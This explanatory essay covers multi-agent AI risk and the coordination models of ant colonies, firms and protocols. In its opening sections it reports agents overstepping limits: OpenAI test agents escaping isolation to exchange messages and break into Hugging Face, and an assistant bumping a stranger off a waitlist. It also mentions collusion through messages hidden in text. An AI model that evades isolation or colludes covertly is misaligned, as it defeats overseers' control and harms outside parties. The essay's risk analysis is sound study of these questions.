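# Societies of cooperating AI agents: how swarms and hierarchies organise them, and the threat they could pose to human society

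## What a society of autonomous agents is, and why people fear it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code or reaching websites. A society of agents is a large number of them exchanging information and dividing work, whether or not anyone designed them to. Such groups are useful to companies because many agents can work on a large job at once, and some programmers already run dozens together. People fear that a big enough group with internet access could do serious harm that nobody asked for and that no member could do alone, and that humans would react too late. This worry was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

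### Agents, tools and links

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This is broad enough to include a thermostat. The agents that worry people today are a narrower kind, made up of a large language model (the sort of program behind ChatGPT) and software that runs it in a loop. In each pass of the loop, the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has and observes the outcome, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026). If its first attempt fails, the agent can try something else on the next pass, unlike a chatbot that stops after one answer.

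Tools set the limits of what an agent can do. A language model on its own only produces text, but with a browser it can fill in forms, and with a brokerage account it can place trades. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, calls the set of possible actions an agent's action space. It distinguishes this from autonomy (how far the agent works without direction) and from the complexity of the goals the agent can pursue. Network access, the ability to reach other computers, services and agents, probably widens the action space more than any other single permission, because everything online with a usable interface becomes a possible tool.

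Agents affect one another through links. A link can be a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that both agents read and write. A shared file lets two agents influence each other even if they never send each other a message.

Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to plan a week in Lisbon. One agent, the coordinator, splits the task into four jobs, assigns each to another agent and combines the results. One agent searches for flights, another searches for flats, a third checks the parents' calendars and the school's term dates, and a fourth adds up the costs. The calendar agent reports that only the second week of April works, so the flight and flat agents narrow their searches. The total is 400 euros over budget, so the coordinator tells the flat agent to look further from the centre. The five agents form a group because each one's next step depends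 on what the others have sent.

Words like "plan" and "tell" can mislead when applied to AI agents. Reid and colleagues use them only to describe behaviour, so an agent "plans" when it produces output that would count as planning if a person produced it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which studied agents that send email and manage files, follows the same rule. The fear of agents does not depend on machines being conscious either. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, that agents can go rogue for various reasons and that sentience is not one of them. In the same article, Russell compared a rogue agent to a chess program that beats its owner.

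### What sets a society apart

Researchers disagree about what counts as a "society" of agents. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) reserves the term for persistent agents living under explicit institutions for roles, budgets, review and shared memory. It notes that others apply the term to any small group of interacting agents, to simulations of human social life, or to agent economies. The looser sense is better for judging danger, because the agents in the July attack had no planned institutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate each agent, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.

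A society of AI agents can be highly capable even if none of its members is, because its capability comes from how their work fits together. Some researchers use the term "patchwork AGI" for the extreme case, in which general intelligence arises from many narrower agents and no single one has it. Much writing on AI risk instead imagines one machine that is more capable than any person. A developer can test a single system before releasing it, but a group of agents from several companies does not exist until they meet. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain that developers still test their systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact.

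Many agents do not make a society either if they have no links between them. Hammond and colleagues observe that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies, but copies that serve different customers without any connection remain separate agents. If five unconnected agents each planned the whole Lisbon trip, the family would get five itineraries, and no agent's work would have altered another's. Keeping agents apart prevents coordination, but they can still fail at the same time. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one design recurs in every copy, which produces correlated errors, meaning mistakes that many agents share because they run the same or similar models.

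Physical drone swarms are different from groups of software agents. An opinion article on Common Dreams describes American strategists who want autonomous weapons to fight as equal members of self-directed robot swarms. Manufacturing limits the number of drones and batteries limit their range, whereas software agents run in data centres and act through networks. News outlets use "swarm" for both, and CBS News (2026), in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, applies it to the OpenAI agents. Researchers use the word more strictly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a swarm as many simple agents whose joint behaviour emerges at a scale beyond the reasoning of any of them. A group of sophisticated language-model agents does not fit that description well, and Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*,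 suggests that "tribe" would be more accurate.

### Two models: the colony and the organisation

Ant colonies show that a group can do complicated work with nobody in charge. No ant instructs another, and even the queen has no authority over the workers, as the World Economic Forum's *Two lessons from ant colony organization* (2016) explains. Each ant responds to what it meets nearby, including scent trails left by other ants. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment stigmergy, and computer scientists have copied it in ant colony optimisation, a well-known method for searching among many possible solutions. Comparing a colony to a human brain is less convincing, because neurons in separate heads cannot exchange signals the way neurons in one brain do. FuturICT's *On Ants and Humanity* (2017) calls the two roughly comparable on the grounds that a million ants with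 250,000 neurons each have 0.25 trillion neurons in total. The ant analogy is also imperfect for AI agents, since each agent can already read, write and program.

In a hierarchy such as a human organisation, some members delegate work to others and collect the results, as the coordinator did with the Lisbon trip. Commercial coding agents already start worker agents in this way. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) describes Gas Town, a system for programmers in which agents with titles such as "Mayor" and "Deacons" monitor one another's work. Firms also have tested safeguards, such as giving each role only the permissions it needs, keeping audit trails, and stopping one person from both proposing and approving a payment. Reid and colleagues think much of this carries over to agents, but they list places where it fails. Agents act faster than a supervisor can follow, and their identities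 are temporary, so the threat of dismissal does not deter them. A workforce of agents can also consist of copies of a single agent, unlike a workforce of people.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists have studied groups of agents since the 1980s, under the name of distributed artificial intelligence. In the 1990s, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed social ability as one of four defining properties of an intelligent agent, along with autonomy, reactivity and pro-activeness (Ko and Jin, 2026, *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*). Early researchers mostly studied how to make such groups function.

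Helbing (2011) argued in *FuturICT*, a proposal for a large European research programme, that networked computer systems were turning into "artificial social systems". He reasoned that their components (computers, phones, trading programs) increasingly made their own decisions, based on an internal picture of the world around them and expectations about the future. Automated trading already carried out most transactions in the financial system. Engineers seldom tested how components behaved together, and Helbing warned that conventionally run networks gave the impression that they "may get out of control".

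Helbing illustrates the mechanism with a Skype outage. In December 2010 Skype sent out a faulty update that crashed most of the relay computers holding its network together. Restarting made sense for each relay, but because they all restarted at about the same time, they flooded Skype's central servers with requests and brought down the service worldwide. Helbing concluded that outsiders have very little control over a tightly connected system, and that designers should set good rules of interaction instead of trying to steer every part.

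The document was a bid for funding, which created a strong incentive to make the problem look large. Helbing's fear also differed from today's. He worried about instability, a collapse that no component aims at, and the programs of 2011 could not discuss a plan with each other. The observation that good parts can make a bad whole has held up better. In *Never mind killer robots*, Yasseri (2017) reported that pairs of Wikipedia editing bots, all built to improve the encyclopaedia, had undone each other's edits for years before anyone noticed.

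Writers on AI safety began to study the subject seriously once language models could act. From 2023 they listed the harms of increasingly "agentic" systems, and in 2024 experimenters tested whether agents could collude by hiding messages in innocent-looking text. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) notes that these tests often used small or simplified settings. Hammond and colleagues then produced the main taxonomy, which separates miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete). They also ran a small experiment with two language models acting as drivers. One had been trained to make way for ambulances by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Either rule works when everyone follows it, but the pair failed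 to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Ten months later, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) still described such risks as largely overlooked, which understates the earlier work but reflects how small the field was.

In 2026 researchers gained real populations of AI agents to study. Moltbook, a social network only for agents, drew hundreds of thousands of them early in the year. Researchers disagreed about whether meaningful social activity was taking place there. Some documented token economies and written manifestos, while others saw only superficial social behaviour. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) proposes that agents coordinate seriously when they face a hard task under a constraint, a condition that was absent on Moltbook. That would explain the contrast with the July attack, though the proposal is based on only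 a couple of incidents.

By the second half of 2026, agents were writing production code and answering customers, and the length of the software tasks they could finish unaided had been rising quickly since late 2024. Reid and colleagues find them weakest where nobody can check the result promptly, as in law or long-range planning. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives booking a restaurant table as an example of what agents can do and doubts their reliability in the physical world. The doubt is reasonable, but the example was out of date by September, because agents had broken into a technology company two months earlier.

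### The argument in five steps

The case for fearing a society of agents runs as follows.

1. Agents can be organised in large numbers. Copies are cheap and the means of linking them exist. Against this, coordination is hard: Ko and Jin imagine smart household objects trying jointly to help a bullied teenager, and show how false alarms, deadlock or one corrupted member could defeat them. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that few businesses deliberately connected their agents at all.

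2. The organised group can do what no member can. A group that merely finishes sooner would be a weaker worry than one that reaches results beyond any member. Wijk and colleagues judged that the July agents passed milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed alone. They inferred this from transcripts, without a controlled comparison.

3. Network access lets the group act on the world. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon told Tuquero that agents could halt institutions people rely on, enter personal computers and gain control of money. Anything that needs hands is harder, and would require machines or cooperative people.

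4. What the group does can depart from what people want. Sometimes a member overreaches: in August 2026 an assistant with orders to book a gym class pushed a stranger off the waiting list. A group can also go wrong while most members behave. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, picture a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, ten sail on and land the catch, and next time fewer turn back.

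5. People may be unable to stop it in time. Failures among agents can spread faster than a person can step in, and Hugging Face needed days to detect the intrusion. On the other hand, agents run on computers that somebody owns and can switch off.

The conclusion requires all five steps to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The July attack arguably met every condition on a small scale, though it fell far short of threatening society: the agents organised, achieved more together, got onto the network, did what OpenAI had not wanted and carried on for days. Most of the disagreement is therefore about scale, and about whether the same steps would hold when defenders expect an attack and much more than a test score is at stake.

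Specialists take the possibility seriously but do not rank it first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including multi-agent risks. Even assuming practical countermeasures, the panel gave each risk more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Multi-agent risks were not among the five rated most severe, which were led by dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. The threshold for catastrophe was uneven, since a loss of 100 billion dollars counted as much as a million deaths, and the figures are averages of opinion with no track record of accuracy. The experts answered in late 2025, more than half a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

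## How ant colonies coordinate without anyone in command

The argument for fearing a society of AI agents begins with the claim that large numbers of agents can organise themselves. Ant colonies do this even though no worker knows what the whole colony needs. Colonies find short routes to food, build elaborate nests and move workers between jobs when conditions change. Biologists can describe several of the mechanisms with equations, and engineers have turned some of those equations into software.

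### Stigmergy

Biologists once had two rival explanations of insect societies, as Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999). The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler treated the colony as a single organism, which didn't explain how the insects coordinate. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud held that each insect works as if it were alone and that any cooperation is an accident. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé found an answer between the two by watching termites rebuild their nests. The termites influence one another through the nest. Grassé called this stigmergy, from the Greek words for "sting" and "work", and defined it as the "stimulation of workers by the performance they have achieved".

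Termites, for example, build regularly spaced pillars that none of them planned. At first they drop pellets of soil at random. The pellets carry a pheromone, a chemical that other termites can smell. Eventually several pellets land close together by chance, and this heap smells more strongly than the ground around it. Passing termites are more likely to drop their own pellets where the smell is strong, so the heap grows and attracts still more. The pheromone also evaporates, so a heap with few visitors loses its smell and stops growing. Because neighbouring heaps compete for the same builders, the pillars that grow end up spaced at regular distances.

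If there are too few termites, the pheromone disappears between one visit and the next, and no pillar forms. Above a critical density, pillars can appear anywhere. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997), in *Self-organization in social insects*, point out that individual termites behave the same way above and below this density. Only the size of the group differs, so someone who studied a small group would never see a pillar.

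Traces can also differ in kind rather than strength. Paper wasps add cells to a comb according to how many walls already surround the empty site. Theraulaz and Bonabeau put the probability that a wasp fills a site at 0.55 for a site with three walls and 0.057 for one with two. In their simulation, wasps that followed these probabilities built a round comb like a natural one, while wasps that filled every suitable site they met built a ragged comb with several lobes. The nest's shape thus depends on how often wasps follow each rule, and no wasp needs an image of the finished comb.

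### The double bridge

Ant trails work on the same principle. Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues tested them in the laboratory with Argentine ants, which lay pheromone as they walk. They connected a nest to food with a bridge that split into two equally long branches, and counted the ants on each. At the start neither branch had any scent, so the ants chose at random. Then, by chance, a few more ants took one branch. Its stronger scent drew others, which added more scent, and soon most of the colony was using it. When the team repeated the experiment, the colony settled on each branch in about half of the trials (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, *Ant Colony Optimization*, 2006).

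In a second experiment, one branch was twice as long as the other. Ants that happened to take the short branch reached the food and returned sooner, so the short branch had more scent on it when the next ants had to choose. In most trials the colony settled on the short branch, although no ant had compared the two lengths.

The researchers described the ants' choices with a simple rule. If A ants have already used the first branch and B ants the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

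P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ).

The counts A and B stand for the amount of pheromone on each branch. The constant k sets how much pheromone has to build up before it affects the choice much, and n sets how strongly ants favour the better-marked branch. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999) report in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* that simulations matched the real ants when k was about 20 and n about 2.

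With those values, trail strengths of 30 and 20 give the first branch a probability of 50² / (50² + 40²), or 0.61, slightly above its 60 per cent share of past traffic. If the trails later reach 130 and 50, the probability rises to 150² / (150² + 70²), or 0.82, well above the branch's 72 per cent share by then, so its lead tends to grow. With n = 1, the same trails would give probabilities of only 0.56 and 0.68, below the branch's past share in each case, and its lead would tend to shrink. The colony commits to one branch only if n is greater than 1.

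In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) found that each ant responds proportionally to differences in scent and does not overreact to small ones. They filmed ants exploring an empty arena, collected about 600,000 observations of their movement, and estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had passed over it. An ant's turn depended on the difference between the scent on its left and right, divided by the total, so scents of 60 and 40 produced the same turn as 600 and 400. Simulated ants that followed this rule still formed trails. The team also showed mathematically that the sharper choice described by the bridge rule appears once ants wobble at random around their preferred direction. The bridge rule is therefore a good description of the colony's behaviour but a poor guide to how an individual ant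 responds to scent.

Evaporation plays little part on the bridge, because an experiment lasts only about an hour. It matters more when food is far away. Theraulaz and Bonabeau explain that the trail to a distant source can vanish between two ants' trips, while the trail to a near one survives, so the colony exploits the nearer source. Crowding also limits the feedback. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a colony with a different food source at the end of each branch. As more ants leave the nest, the colony first chooses at random, then forms a single trail, and then forms two when the food becomes crowded.

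### Who does which job

A colony also has to divide its workers between tasks such as foraging, cleaning and feeding the larvae. Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz explained how it could do so with response thresholds. Each task gives off a signal, for instance the smell of waste, and each ant has a threshold, the strength of signal at which it is likely to start work. If the signal is s and the ant's threshold is t, then in each unit of time an idle ant starts the task with probability

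P = s² / (s² + t²).

When the signal is 5, an ant with a threshold of 2 starts work with probability 25/29, or 0.86, and an ant with a threshold of 10 starts with probability 25/125, or 0.20. Both ants follow the same rule, but the first looks like a specialist and the second looks lazy.

The signal grows when no ant does the task and weakens when ants work on it. Suppose the waste adds 6 units of smell per minute and each working ant removes 3. The smell holds steady when two ants are working, without any ant having to count the workers. If a biologist removes all the ants with low thresholds, the smell rises. When it reaches 20, the ants with a threshold of 10 start work with probability 400/500, or 0.80, and take over from the missing specialists.

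E. O. Wilson had seen this happen in 1984 in *Pheidole*, a genus of ants with small workers called minors and large ones called majors. He removed minors until the majors outnumbered them, and within an hour the majors took over work that minors usually do. In *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000) call the model's agreement with such results remarkable. Their graph rescales Wilson's counts to the simulation's range, so the agreement is in the shape of the curve.

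Fixed thresholds cannot explain how workers that start out the same come to specialise. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998) modelled workers whose threshold for a task falls while they do it and rises while they do something else. When they simulated five identical workers with two tasks, three came to specialise in one task and two in the other. In a larger simulation, they removed all 50 specialists in one task and later put them back. After a short absence the specialists resumed their jobs, but after a long one their replacements kept them. This was a prediction for biologists to test, supported only by suggestive evidence from wasps.

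Ants can also regulate work by meeting one another. Deborah Gordon, a biologist at Stanford University, has for decades studied harvester ants, which gather seeds in the deserts of the American Southwest. The seeds are scattered, so a trail to any one of them would be little use, and an ant loses water while searching in the dry heat. Foragers wait near the nest entrance and are more likely to leave when others are returning with seeds more often. A forager usually stays out until it finds a seed, so frequent returns mean that food is plentiful. When food is scarce, foragers return less often and fewer ants go out.

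The ants identify one another by touching each other with their antennae and detecting the waxy chemicals on their bodies, which differ between colonies and between jobs. In 2003 Michael Greene and Gordon showed that these chemicals are enough for recognition, even without a live ant. They held back the patrollers, the ants that go out first each morning, and dropped glass beads coated with patrollers' chemicals into the nest. Foragers responded as if the patrollers had returned. In 2015 Fernando Esponda and Gordon proposed that no ant carries a complete record of the colony's smell. In their account, each ant learns to tell nestmates from strangers based on the ants it has met, so some ants will attack an intruder that others let pass. The colony can still repel the intruder if enough ants react.

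### From trails to an algorithm

Marco Dorigo and colleagues based a method of computation on ant trails in the early 1990s. They first tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. The number of possible tours grows so fast with the number of cities that a computer cannot try them all. In this method, called ant colony optimisation, each simulated ant builds a complete tour, one city at a time. It prefers short links between cities and links with a lot of artificial pheromone, which is a number stored for each link.

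When all the ants have finished, the program updates the pheromone τ on every link:

new τ = (1 − ρ) × old τ + the sum of Q/L over all ants that used the link.

Here ρ is the share of pheromone that evaporates in each round, L is the length of an ant's whole tour and Q is a constant. A short tour therefore leaves more pheromone on its links than a long one. Dorigo's early experiments used ρ = 0.5 and Q = 100. Suppose a link starts with 4 units. Half evaporates, leaving 2. Two ants that used the link, on tours of length 50 and 100, then add 2 units and 1 unit, bringing the total to 5. If no ant used the link, it would have only 0.125 units after five rounds.

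Evaporation reduces the influence of the program's early, mostly random tours. The ants also need their preference for short links, because if they followed pheromone alone, they would soon all repeat the same mediocre tour, which Dorigo's team called stagnation. Without pheromone, they would tend to go to the nearest city each time and learn nothing from one another.

The simulated ants are more capable than real ones. They remember which cities they have visited, and they wait until they have finished a tour before laying any pheromone, so that the amount can reflect the tour's quality. The two most successful variants that Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle describe also give up some decentralisation. In both, only the ant with the best tour lays pheromone at the end of a round, so the program has to compare the whole colony's results. One variant also caps the pheromone on each link, while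 the other removes a little as each ant passes, which makes the next ant more likely to choose a different link.

By 2000 the approach had a mixed but respectable record. The original version did not match the best specialised methods for the travelling salesman problem, but later versions came close when the program also improved each tour with small changes. AntNet, a version for routing data through communication networks, beat several leading methods on a set of benchmarks. In each case a person had decided what counted as a good solution, and the swarm searched for one. Real ants follow rules shaped by natural selection rather than by a designer.

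### Strengths and weaknesses of the colony

The absence of a leader makes a colony hard to disable. If an enemy kills some of the foragers, the colony loses labour but no plan is lost, and other ants can follow the trail if it survives. The queen is the exception, because most colonies have no other source of new workers. In some species she also guides construction. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues describe termites that build a chamber around their queen at a distance set by the pheromone she gives off. When researchers replaced her with a wax dummy, the workers did not build.

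A colony can also grow without giving each ant more communication to handle. If every member of a group had to message every other, 10 members would need 45 links and 100 members would need 4,950. An ant only needs to sense the ground in front of it, however many ants there are. Beckers and Goss, in *Colony size, communication and ant foraging strategy*, argue that a small colony can rely on individuals learning what to do and where to go, whereas a large one cannot and so adds chemical communication. Growth does bring diminishing returns. In ant colony optimisation, too few ants cannot replace pheromone as fast as it evaporates, but beyond a certain number, extra ants slow the program down without improving the results much.

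The feedback that finds a good path can also trap a colony on a bad one. Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants only the long branch of a bridge, and 30 minutes later opened a branch half as long. The colonies stayed on the long branch across 18 trials. Under the choice rule, if 200 ants have used the old branch and none the new one, the next ant takes the new branch with a probability of only 20² / (20² + 220²), or about 0.008. Pheromone evaporates slowly, so waiting an hour does not help much.

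Colonies of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, reliably choose the short branch, even if it appears after a trail has formed on the long one, because the ants combine individual memory with trail-following. Partway along the long branch, an ant can notice that it is walking almost at right angles to the direction it wants, and it often turns back. The colony needs individuals that sometimes leave the old trail, since more ants following it would only strengthen it.

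When a group of army ant foragers loses contact with the main column, the ants may start following one another in a circle. They keep running until they die of exhaustion, according to an account quoted by the New Statesman. Researchers have reproduced these circular mills in the laboratory and explained them with simple rules of movement that normally keep each ant with its colony.

Insects also respond to false signals. The mud wasp *Paralastor* builds a curved funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and each finished stage prompts the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The new hole resembled the nest hole where building starts, so the wasp, after inspecting the damage several times, built a second funnel on top of the first. Greene and Gordon's glass beads misled foragers in a similar way, because the ants could not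 tell that no patroller was there. An insect that responds only to a trace cannot check whether the trace has its usual meaning.

### What carries over to software agents

Whether AI agents use stigmergy depends on the definition. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle restrict it to communication that is non-symbolic and local, so that an insect has to visit a place to pick up the information there. A text file on a server meets neither condition, since it contains language and an agent can open it from anywhere. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, defines stigmergy more broadly as work leaving a trace that stimulates further work by the same agent or others. That definition includes a half-finished program in a shared folder and the messages that agents left in shared storage during the July attack. It is more useful for judging risk because it draws attention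 to any place where agents can both read and write, even if they never run at the same time.

A scent trail evaporates unless ants renew it, but a file stays the same until somebody changes or deletes it, so a wrong note can mislead agents for months. Engineers can imitate evaporation by giving notes an expiry date or by reducing the weight of old ones, much as Dorigo's program does with ρ. They would have to choose the rate carefully, because notes that expire too soon are useless, like pheromone that fades before too small a group of termites can renew it.

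Thresholds also work well in machines, at least in simple settings. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz describe a group of miniature robots that gathered pucks to maintain the group's energy supply. Each robot left the nest when the supply fell below its own threshold, and this was enough to organise the work. Copies of one language model may lack the variety that makes thresholds effective in ants. If 100 agents all have a threshold of 10 and the signal reaches 10, the expected number starting at once under the formula is about 50, even if the job needs only two. The Skype relays that all restarted together failed in a similar way. A designer can prevent this by giving agents different thresholds or random waiting times.

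Of the features of an ant colony, shared purpose carries over least to AI agents. The workers in a colony are usually sisters, and most never reproduce. They pass on their genes mainly by helping the queen reproduce, so natural selection has favoured workers that serve the colony. Two copies of an AI model are more alike than any two sisters, but their tasks may conflict. One copy might negotiate a price for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. Their similarity makes it easy for them to understand each other and makes correlated errors likely, but it does not give them a common goal.

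The largest difference between ants and AI agents is that agents can read and plan. An ant cannot ask why a trail exists, but an agent can test a note it finds and leave a correction, so a group of agents should be better than ants at escaping lock-in. This advantage is smaller if all the agents run the same model, because a false note that convinces one will probably convince the rest. Agents can also use language to leave false notes on purpose, or to persuade others to join a plan that will take weeks. If one agent divides a job into parts and assigns them to others, a group that started as a swarm becomes a hierarchy.

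## How hierarchies and firms coordinate through delegation

Companies, armies and governments are hierarchies, and so are many systems of AI agents. A coordinator can plan a job that nobody in the group has done before, which an ant colony cannot do. But the group then depends on the coordinator's judgement and on how accurately instructions are passed down.

### Why groups use rank

A hierarchy, like a scent trail, lets a group coordinate without every member messaging every other. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the July attack, and a group of that size has 719,400 pairs. If each agent talks only to one superior and to its own subordinates, the group forms a tree with 1,199 links, one for every agent except the one at the top.

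The height of the tree depends on the span of control, which the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) defined in *The Architecture of Complexity* as the number of subordinates who report directly to one boss. With a span of ten, the top agent directs 10 others, those direct 100, and those direct 1,000. These three layers hold 1,110 of the 1,199 agents, so the remaining 89 need a fourth layer. About 120 agents then have subordinates, so a tenth of the group spends at least some time on coordination. A span of 35 would reduce the tree to two layers, but each coordinator would have to keep track of 35 agents.

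With fewer links, some messages take longer to arrive. Two agents at the bottom of different branches of the four-layer tree may have to communicate through seven others. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes designs that add direct links between branches to shorten such routes. People in companies form these links without a designer. Simon remarked that the formal hierarchy of a human organisation exists only on paper, because employees also deal with colleagues outside their line of command.

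A superior can also settle disagreements between subordinates. According to *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), clear authority reduces the indecision and oscillation that can occur in teams of equals. On the Lisbon trip, the flight agent might move the departure to Tuesday because fares are lower, and the flat agent might move it back to Saturday because the owner rents out the flat by the week. Two equals could keep changing the date for a long time, but a coordinator can compare the total costs and fix it.

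### Simon's watchmakers

Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain the benefit of dividing up a job. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves, then joins ten units into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

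Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus needs to add 1,000 parts in a row without one, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Hora needs to add only ten in a row, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, but he must do this 111 times per watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself). If each part takes a minute, Hora finishes a watch in just under 20 hours on average, and Tempus in more than four years of continuous work. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rough estimate was 4,000, because he counted only five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, when most attempts succeed and take the full ten.

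An AI agent writing a large program can be interrupted in similar ways, by an error at any step or a lost connection. If it saves and tests each component as it goes, a failure will destroy one component rather than the whole program.

Testing each part of a task is as important as dividing the task up. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting. AI agents can get similar feedback from a verifier, a test that shows whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a check that a program runs. A coordinator that can test only the finished product doesn't get this benefit, however many agents share the work.

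The watchmakers are a weaker argument for having bosses. Hora gives no orders, and his advantage comes entirely from the design of the watch. Termites also build durable structures without a supervisor. Simon used "hierarchy" for anything composed of parts within parts, including books and diamonds, and treated the chain of command as a special case.

Delegation also works better when the parts of a job are fairly independent. Simon compared an organisation to a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms last for days. After those first hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Departments are like the rooms. Employees mostly deal with people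 in their own department, so a manager can get by with a short summary from each department. If every part of a job affects every other, as when several writers revise the plot of one novel, the summaries will leave out details that people working on the other parts need.

### The contract net protocol

A manager in a company usually knows who can do what, but a program on a network may lack this information. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) therefore had computers find one another by a process similar to tendering for contracts. One of the networks he simulated tracks vehicles over a wide area. Some of its computers have sensors but little processing power, and others have processing power but no sensors. Computer 25 has no sensors, so it needs other computers to supply it with signals.

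1. Announce. Computer 25 broadcasts a short description of the task. The message also gives the conditions for applying (a sensor, and a position in area A), the information that a bid must contain and a deadline.

2. Bid. Computer 42 meets the conditions. It ranks the announcements it has received by distance and waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case a nearer one appears. Then it sends that manager its position and a list of its three sensors.

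3. Award. Computer 25 compares the bids and picks a set of contractors that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. It awards computer 42 a contract to use two of its three sensors.

4. Report. Computer 42 sends back its results, either all at the end or in instalments.

The contractor and the manager choose each other by different criteria. The contractor prefers a nearby manager because communication is easier, while the manager selects contractors that are spread out.

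A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager. Repeated subcontracting produces a hierarchy that fits the job and dissolves when the job is done. A computer can manage one contract while working on another, so its rank depends on the contract. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect this and announce the task again. If a manager cancels a contract, the contractor stops work on it and ends any subcontracts. New computers can join by listening for announcements, without being assigned a place.

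If no computer bids for a task, the manager can request an immediate reply from any that are busy, ineligible or giving priority to other tasks. If they are all busy, the manager waits, and if they are all ineligible, it can relax the eligibility conditions. On a heavily loaded network, more task announcements would only add to the traffic, so idle computers announce that they are available instead.

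When many agents broadcast tasks, the number of messages again becomes a problem. If each of 1,200 agents announced one task to all the others, the network would have to deliver about 1.4 million messages before any agent had bid. Smith's protocol therefore lets managers announce a task to only a few likely candidates, or award a contract directly to a computer already known to be suitable.

Horling and Lesser point out that managers in this scheme are short-sighted, because each considers only its own task. One might hire the only agent that knows Portuguese for a job any agent could do, just before another manager needs a Portuguese translator. Smith also assumed that all the computers were working towards the same solution, so none had a reason to exaggerate its abilities. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) likewise defined its subject as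 cooperative problem-solving. Agents from rival companies would have a reason to exaggerate, and a language model may overstate its abilities even without one.

### Teams, markets and federations

Groups can also coordinate in ways that fall between a swarm and a strict hierarchy. In a 2005 survey, Horling and Lesser describe about ten ways to organise software agents and conclude that none is best in every situation. The survey long predates large language models, but its account of the trade-offs still applies.

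Members of a team share a goal and keep one another informed about it. In Milind Tambe's STEAM system, an agent that picks a team task announces its intention and waits for the other agents involved to commit. If any of them later finds that the goal is already met or cannot be reached, it must tell the rest before acting on the discovery. This stops agents from continuing pointless work, but it requires many more messages.

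A market coordinates through prices. In a factory-scheduling system that Horling and Lesser describe, each job has a value and a deadline, and an agent bids for machine time on its behalf. Valuable jobs get the slots they need and lower-value ones move to less popular hours, although no bidder knows the whole schedule. Bidders can cheat, and one remedy is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one agent values an hour of machine time at 10 euros and its only rival bids 7. The first agent pays 7 whether it bids 10 or 8, and it loses the hour if it bids 6, so it gains nothing by understating the value. The auction doesn't prevent collusion, since the rival could agree to bid 2 in return for a favour.

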